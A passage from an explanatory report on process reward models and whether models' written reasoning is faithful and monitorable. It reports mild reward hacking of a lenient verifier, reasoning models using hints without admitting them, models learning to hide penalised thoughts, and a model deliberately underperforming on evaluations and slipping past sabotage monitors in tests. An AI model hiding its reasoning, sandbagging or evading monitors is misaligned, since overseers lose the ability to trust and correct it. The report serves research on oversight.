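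ThinkPRM did better than the ordinary PRM in two tests outside mathematics. On 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions, it led by 8 percentage points, or about seven questions. On 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it led by 4.5 points, or nine problems. Part of the physics lead arose because the ordinary PRM's accuracy fell sharply when it had 32 solutions to choose from.

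The results suggest that a model that writes out its checks can use knowledge it did not learn from the mathematics labels. However, physics and programming are among the subjects closest to mathematics, and Khalifa and colleagues did not test law or history. They also included no outcome model in these two tests. Lee and colleagues' generative ORM later beat their generative PRM on the full GPQA-Diamond, though they had trained both models on MMLU-Pro, which has noisier labels.

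Khalifa and colleagues also noticed that ThinkPRM is more likely to reject a step once it has rejected an earlier one. In a legal argument with several independent grounds, one doubtful ground could therefore lower the scores of the others.

### Step rewards from a known answer

Researchers can also score steps in these subjects without a reward model. In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored steps using the probabilities that the model in training assigns to text, and avoided multiple-choice guessing by asking for short written answers. One of their datasets, DROP, tests reading comprehension with questions that require sorting or arithmetic. The other contains medical exam questions.

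For each question, the model sees the right answer and writes several lines of reasoning that lead to it. The one that makes the right answer most probable becomes the reference. The model also answers the question without help, and the method cuts this trace into pieces of equal length. Each piece except the last is scored by how much the trace so far helps to predict the rest of the reference:

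$$r_i=\max_t\left[\log \pi(s_t\mid q,p_i)-\log \pi(s_t\mid q,\tilde p)\right]$$

Here q is the question, $p_i$ is the trace up to piece i, $s_t$ is the reference from point t on, and $\tilde p$ is a masked version of the trace. If the trace raises the probability of some remaining part of the reference from 0.01 to 0.04, the piece scores log 4, or about 1.39. The last piece's score is the log probability of the right answer. Later pieces count for more, which gives the model some freedom to explore at the start. As in VeriGate, the step scores matter only when every sampled answer to a question is wrong.

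The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. Each score below is the average of three model judges' verdicts on whether the final answers were correct.

| Training | DROP | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 21.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with an outcome reward | 68.4% | 22.4% |
| Probability of the right answer as reward (RLPR) | 67.6% | 22.9% |
| P2S | 70.7% | 24.3% |
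| P2S, all pieces weighted equally | 68.0% | – |
| P2S, reference chosen at random | 66.2% | – |

P2S gave the best result on both datasets, but with a randomly chosen reference or equal weights, using step rewards gave worse results than using none. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so the 1.3-point gain over RLPR on the medical questions is weak evidence that P2S is better.

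These scores have the same limitation as rollout estimates. They measure whether a trace is heading towards a line of reasoning the model invented to justify a known answer. If that line is unsound, or if a question has two good arguments, a sound step can score badly. Zhong and colleagues graded only the final answers, so there is no evidence that P2S made the reasoning more accurate.

Grading written answers also requires a judge to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing, and judges can get this wrong. One comparison model was trained on the verdicts of a small verifier that was also one of the three judges. On the medical questions, the verifier accepted 27.5% of that model's answers, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 19.2% and GPT-4o 17.2%. The paper takes this as a sign that the verifier is unreliable. The verifier was already lenient before the model was trained, when it accepted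 27.0% of the answers and the other two judges accepted 19.2%.

A better baseline is a model trained only to imitate correct answers, which is roughly where the verifier-trained model began. The imitation-only model scored 22.7%, 20.8% and 20.0%. Training on the verifier's verdicts raised the score the verifier gave by nearly five points, while the scores from the other two judges fell. This looks like mild reward hacking, even though the verifier had the correct answer and only had to compare two short pieces of text.

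## Whether the graded steps are the steps the model used

Even a perfect step checker grades only what a model writes, and the model may have reached its answer in some other way. Suppose a model remembers that the answer to the pens problem is 40, and then writes 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 + 4 = 40. Both steps are valid, but neither affected the answer. A trace is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from validity, since a model can also rely completely on a false step.

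Whether the model used the graded steps matters less when the steps are themselves the product. A mathematician who wants a proof can use any valid one, however the model found it, and the same goes for a Sudoku move or a risk-of-bias form with accurate answers. It matters more when the steps are only a report of how the model reached something else, such as a forecast or a loan decision. The access-control program could score stated reasons exactly, but the prompt had already supplied the decision, so the scores showed whether the reasons justified that decision, not how the model would have made one. Many tasks contain both kinds of step, as when a coding agent reports its reasoning and then produces a patch.

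If a model's written steps are unfaithful, rewarding better steps may improve the text without changing how the model reaches answers. A supervisor who reads the steps for signs of trouble may also miss the real reason for an action.

### Mazes with checkable search traces

It is hard to tell whether a language model used its written steps, partly because prose can be read in several ways. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models from scratch on a task where a program can check every line of the trace.

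The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contains a maze, a trace of how the search algorithm A\* solved it, and the path. A\* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5). The trace first "creates" the start cell with g = 0 and h = 3, which puts it on the list, and then "closes" it, which takes it off. If the cell at (1, 4) is free, a later line creates it with g = 1 and h = 2.

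A program replays the trace and rejects it if any line breaks the algorithm's rules, for example by creating a cell inside a wall or closing one that isn't on the list. It also rejects the trace if the model's final path differs from the one the search found.

The researchers trained some models on correct traces and others on *swapped* traces, where each maze came with a correct path but with the record of a search through a different maze. They later trained both kinds of model further with GRPO. The table shows results for two types of maze, with separate models for each, and counts valid traces only among the mazes that the model solved.

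| Training | Mazes without loops: solved | Valid traces | Randomly placed walls: solved | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct traces, then GRPO | 89.6% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Swapped traces, then GRPO | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

The paper describes a pronounced lack of correlation between correct solutions and valid traces, but this claim is too strong for the mazes without loops. Nearly all of these mazes that the model solved had valid traces, and the unsolved ones should have had almost none, because a valid trace has to lead to the path that the model gives.

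The connection was weaker with randomly placed walls, and GRPO weakened it further. Out of 1,000 test mazes, the model solved about 456 with a valid trace before GRPO and about 387 afterwards, so the whole increase in solved mazes came from solutions with invalid traces. In chess, outcome training similarly made the chosen move less consistent with the trace.

The models trained on swapped traces solved more mazes than the models trained on correct traces, and on mazes without loops they did far better than a model trained on paths alone. Writing a trace clearly helped, even though the trace described a search through some other maze and so could not have been a derivation of the path. Perhaps the extra text gives a model more computation before it produces a path. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the trace may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely,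 whether or not a person can make sense of it. Consistency also seems to matter, because accuracy fell when the researchers swapped only a small share of the traces and recovered as the share grew.

Another experiment used fewer training examples and tested mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. Among solved mazes, the share with a valid trace fell from 87.9% at familiar lengths to 51.8% at the longest. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned the style of the algorithm and not how it works. Some of the fall is due to the traces being longer, since one bad line invalidates the whole trace. At about five tokens per line, the longest traces have around 850 lines, and one random error in every 1,300 lines would leave about half of them valid. But accuracy also fell, from 67.8% to 16.2%, so the model had not learned a method that works at all lengths.

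The models had about 380 million parameters and had never learned a human language, and nobody would normally train a model on traces from the wrong problem. However, the researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary language model, Qwen3-8B, in the same ways and report largely similar results. The experiment shows that a trace can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary models. The researchers did not try rewarding valid traces, so the experiment also does not show whether process supervision would make this rarer.

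### Splitting a question to make the trace matter

Anthropic had already tried to make language models depend more on their written steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of prompting a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary trace. In the second, it split the question into subquestions and answered them all in one context. In the third, called *factored decomposition*, it answered each subquestion in a separate context, without seeing the original question.

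One of their examples asks whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With factored decomposition, the model writes a question about when each band formed, and two separate calls return the answers 1996 and 2004. It then receives the original question with these answers and picks "yes". Ought's programs for reading medical papers worked in much the same way.

To test faithfulness, the researchers had the model insert a mistake into a step and rewrite everything after it, then checked whether the final answer changed. In another test, the user mentioned a wrong answer and said it was probably right. The results cover 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets.

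| | Ordinary trace | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Separate contexts gave the best result on both tests of faithfulness but lowered accuracy by about four points. They help because a call that asks only when Paramore formed doesn't include the user's suggestion, so the suggestion can't influence the response. In the other two conditions, the suggestion often changed the answer, and the researchers never saw it mentioned in a trace.

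The test with inserted mistakes is less conclusive than it looks. Given a few worked examples and no trace, the model answered 79.7% of the questions correctly, so most of them didn't require written reasoning, and a mistake in the trace was less likely to change the answer. A model that follows its own steps closely may also notice the mistake and correct it, which leaves the answer the same.

In the 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic researchers applied planted suggestions to reasoning models, which write long traces before they respond. The researchers put a hint about the answer into the prompt, looked for cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint. The models often used a hint without mentioning it.

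Reasoning models may still be more faithful than models without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful, although the study used only suggestions from a user on one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding such suggestions to the prompts. One sign is that a model answers "yes" when asked if one river is longer than another, answers "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, and gives a plausible argument both times. Reasoning models generally did better on this test too, but they were not entirely faithful.

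### The cost of rewarding private reasoning

The text a reasoning model writes before its visible response is usually called its *chain of thought*. One reason for developers not to grade it during training is that they can then read it for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reinforcement learning teaches a model that the chain of thought is a private space where nothing it writes will be punished, and also favours whatever writing helps it reach a rewarded answer. *Monitorability* is how well developers can identify properties of a model's actions, such as whether an action will cause harm.

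Grading the chain of thought can make it a less reliable record of the steps the model used, because the model can learn to write whatever the grader rewards. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to hide them and keep misbehaving. Rewarding valid algebra is probably less dangerous than penalising bad intentions, since a model gains little by hiding a plan from a checker that tests only for false equations. But a model judge told broadly to reward "good reasoning" might well penalise bad intentions as well as false equations.

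OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought directly, but its report *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* says the company did so by accident in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of its Instant and mini models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to damage monitorability. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with the analysis.

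OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A trainer who follows this rule cannot use a model judge or a PRM to reward steps in the chain of thought.

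Keeping graders away from the chain of thought may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that same month, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to do this. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and its other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions.

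Some causes of a mismatch between the steps a model writes and the steps it uses are unrelated to graders. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control their chain of thought when they use one. Models that predict text better before any reinforcement learning also reason better without a chain of thought, as do models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control. Both measures are imperfect, but the researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

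Astra also reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reported that this alarmed several safety experts, mainly because they feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

It may be possible to train the chain of thought without these drawbacks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for chains of thought that reduce a reader's uncertainty about the model's output. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so the model has none to fool. It improved monitorability in three models that had lost some of it, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. In models that hadn't lost any, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. However, it doesn't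 reward valid steps, so a chain of thought full of false equations could still earn a high reward if it helped a reader predict the wrong answer.

### Grading a separate trace

One possible solution is to leave the chain of thought ungraded and have the model submit a second trace, written for the grader, along with its answer. A step checker scores this second trace without access to the chain of thought.

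Grading the steps works well where the steps are the product. A checker can judge a submitted proof or a risk-of-bias form without knowing what false starts came before it. Where the steps are a report of the model's reasoning, however, the model could settle on an answer in private and then write a plausible account of how it might have reached it. Step rewards would make that account more plausible. *Lie to Me* cites work suggesting that private reasoning may be more faithful than visible output, so the trainer could be grading the less faithful of the two.

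The two traces are also difficult to keep separate in practice. The simplest failure is a mistake in the training software. OpenAI has had such accidents, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

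Preventing the grader from reading the chain of thought is a worthwhile precaution, but even with flawless software, the reward would still influence the chain of thought indirectly. GRPO normally makes everything in a high-scoring response more likely, including the private reasoning. If a submission scored well because the model had privately worked out what the checker rewards, training reinforces that planning. A trainer could apply the step reward only to the submitted text and train the chain of thought on the reward for the final answer. This should reduce the influence, but the same network writes both texts, so a habit learned in one may still spread to the other. These effects may be small.

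Researchers could test whether the reward mainly affects how a model presents its reasoning by scoring its private reasoning without using those scores in training. If the submitted traces kept improving while the private reasoning got worse or stopped matching them, the reward would be training the model in presentation. This test works only if someone can score the private reasoning, which is easier in arithmetic than in a field with no agreed steps.

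### Domains where faithfulness is testable

A model that can solve a problem without writing out steps doesn't need its trace, so it helps if a domain's problems are too long to solve this way. A simple check is to compare accuracy with and without a trace. In the 2023 experiment on splitting questions, an ordinary trace raised accuracy only from 79.7% to 86.0%, whereas in the mazes without loops, correct traces raised it from 10.0% to 79.9%. Models are getting better at reasoning without writing, so researchers would have to repeat the check for each new model, and a generator that can make longer problems is useful.

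A model can benefit from writing steps even when their content is wrong. The maze models trained on swapped traces did much better than a model that wrote no trace, even though their traces described the wrong maze. The length of a trace is also an unreliable sign of how much work a problem requires. On mazes unlike those in training, the length of one model's traces had almost no relation to how much searching the maze required. Given 100 grids with no maze to solve, the model found a path in only five and often wrote until it ran out of space.

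A better test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Domains with exact rules make this more informative, because researchers can calculate what the new answer should be. Suppose a model has to look up the number of pens in a box, records 12, and works out that 3 boxes and 4 loose pens make 40. A researcher changes the recorded number to 15 and has the model continue from there. If the model uses that step, it should answer 49. If it still answers 40, it is getting the number from somewhere else. Changing 3 × 12 = 36 to 3 × 12 = 38 would be a worse test, because a good model may correct the error.

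In the chess experiment, altering the win rates in a trace changed the final move much more often after training with step rewards than after training on outcomes alone. This is some of the best evidence that process supervision can make a model depend more on the steps it writes. However, the traces had a rigid format, and a simple rule was supposed to determine the final move from the win rates.

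A model can depend on a trace and still use it in a way that readers miss. The loan agent, for example, had to rely on its own rewritten application, but it had hidden the applicant's nationality in the tone. Changing a stated figure would not have exposed this, but rewording the application might have. *Lie to Me* lists paraphrasing among the established tests of faithfulness. If rewording a trace without changing its meaning changes the answer, the model is relying on something that a checker of the stated steps would not see.
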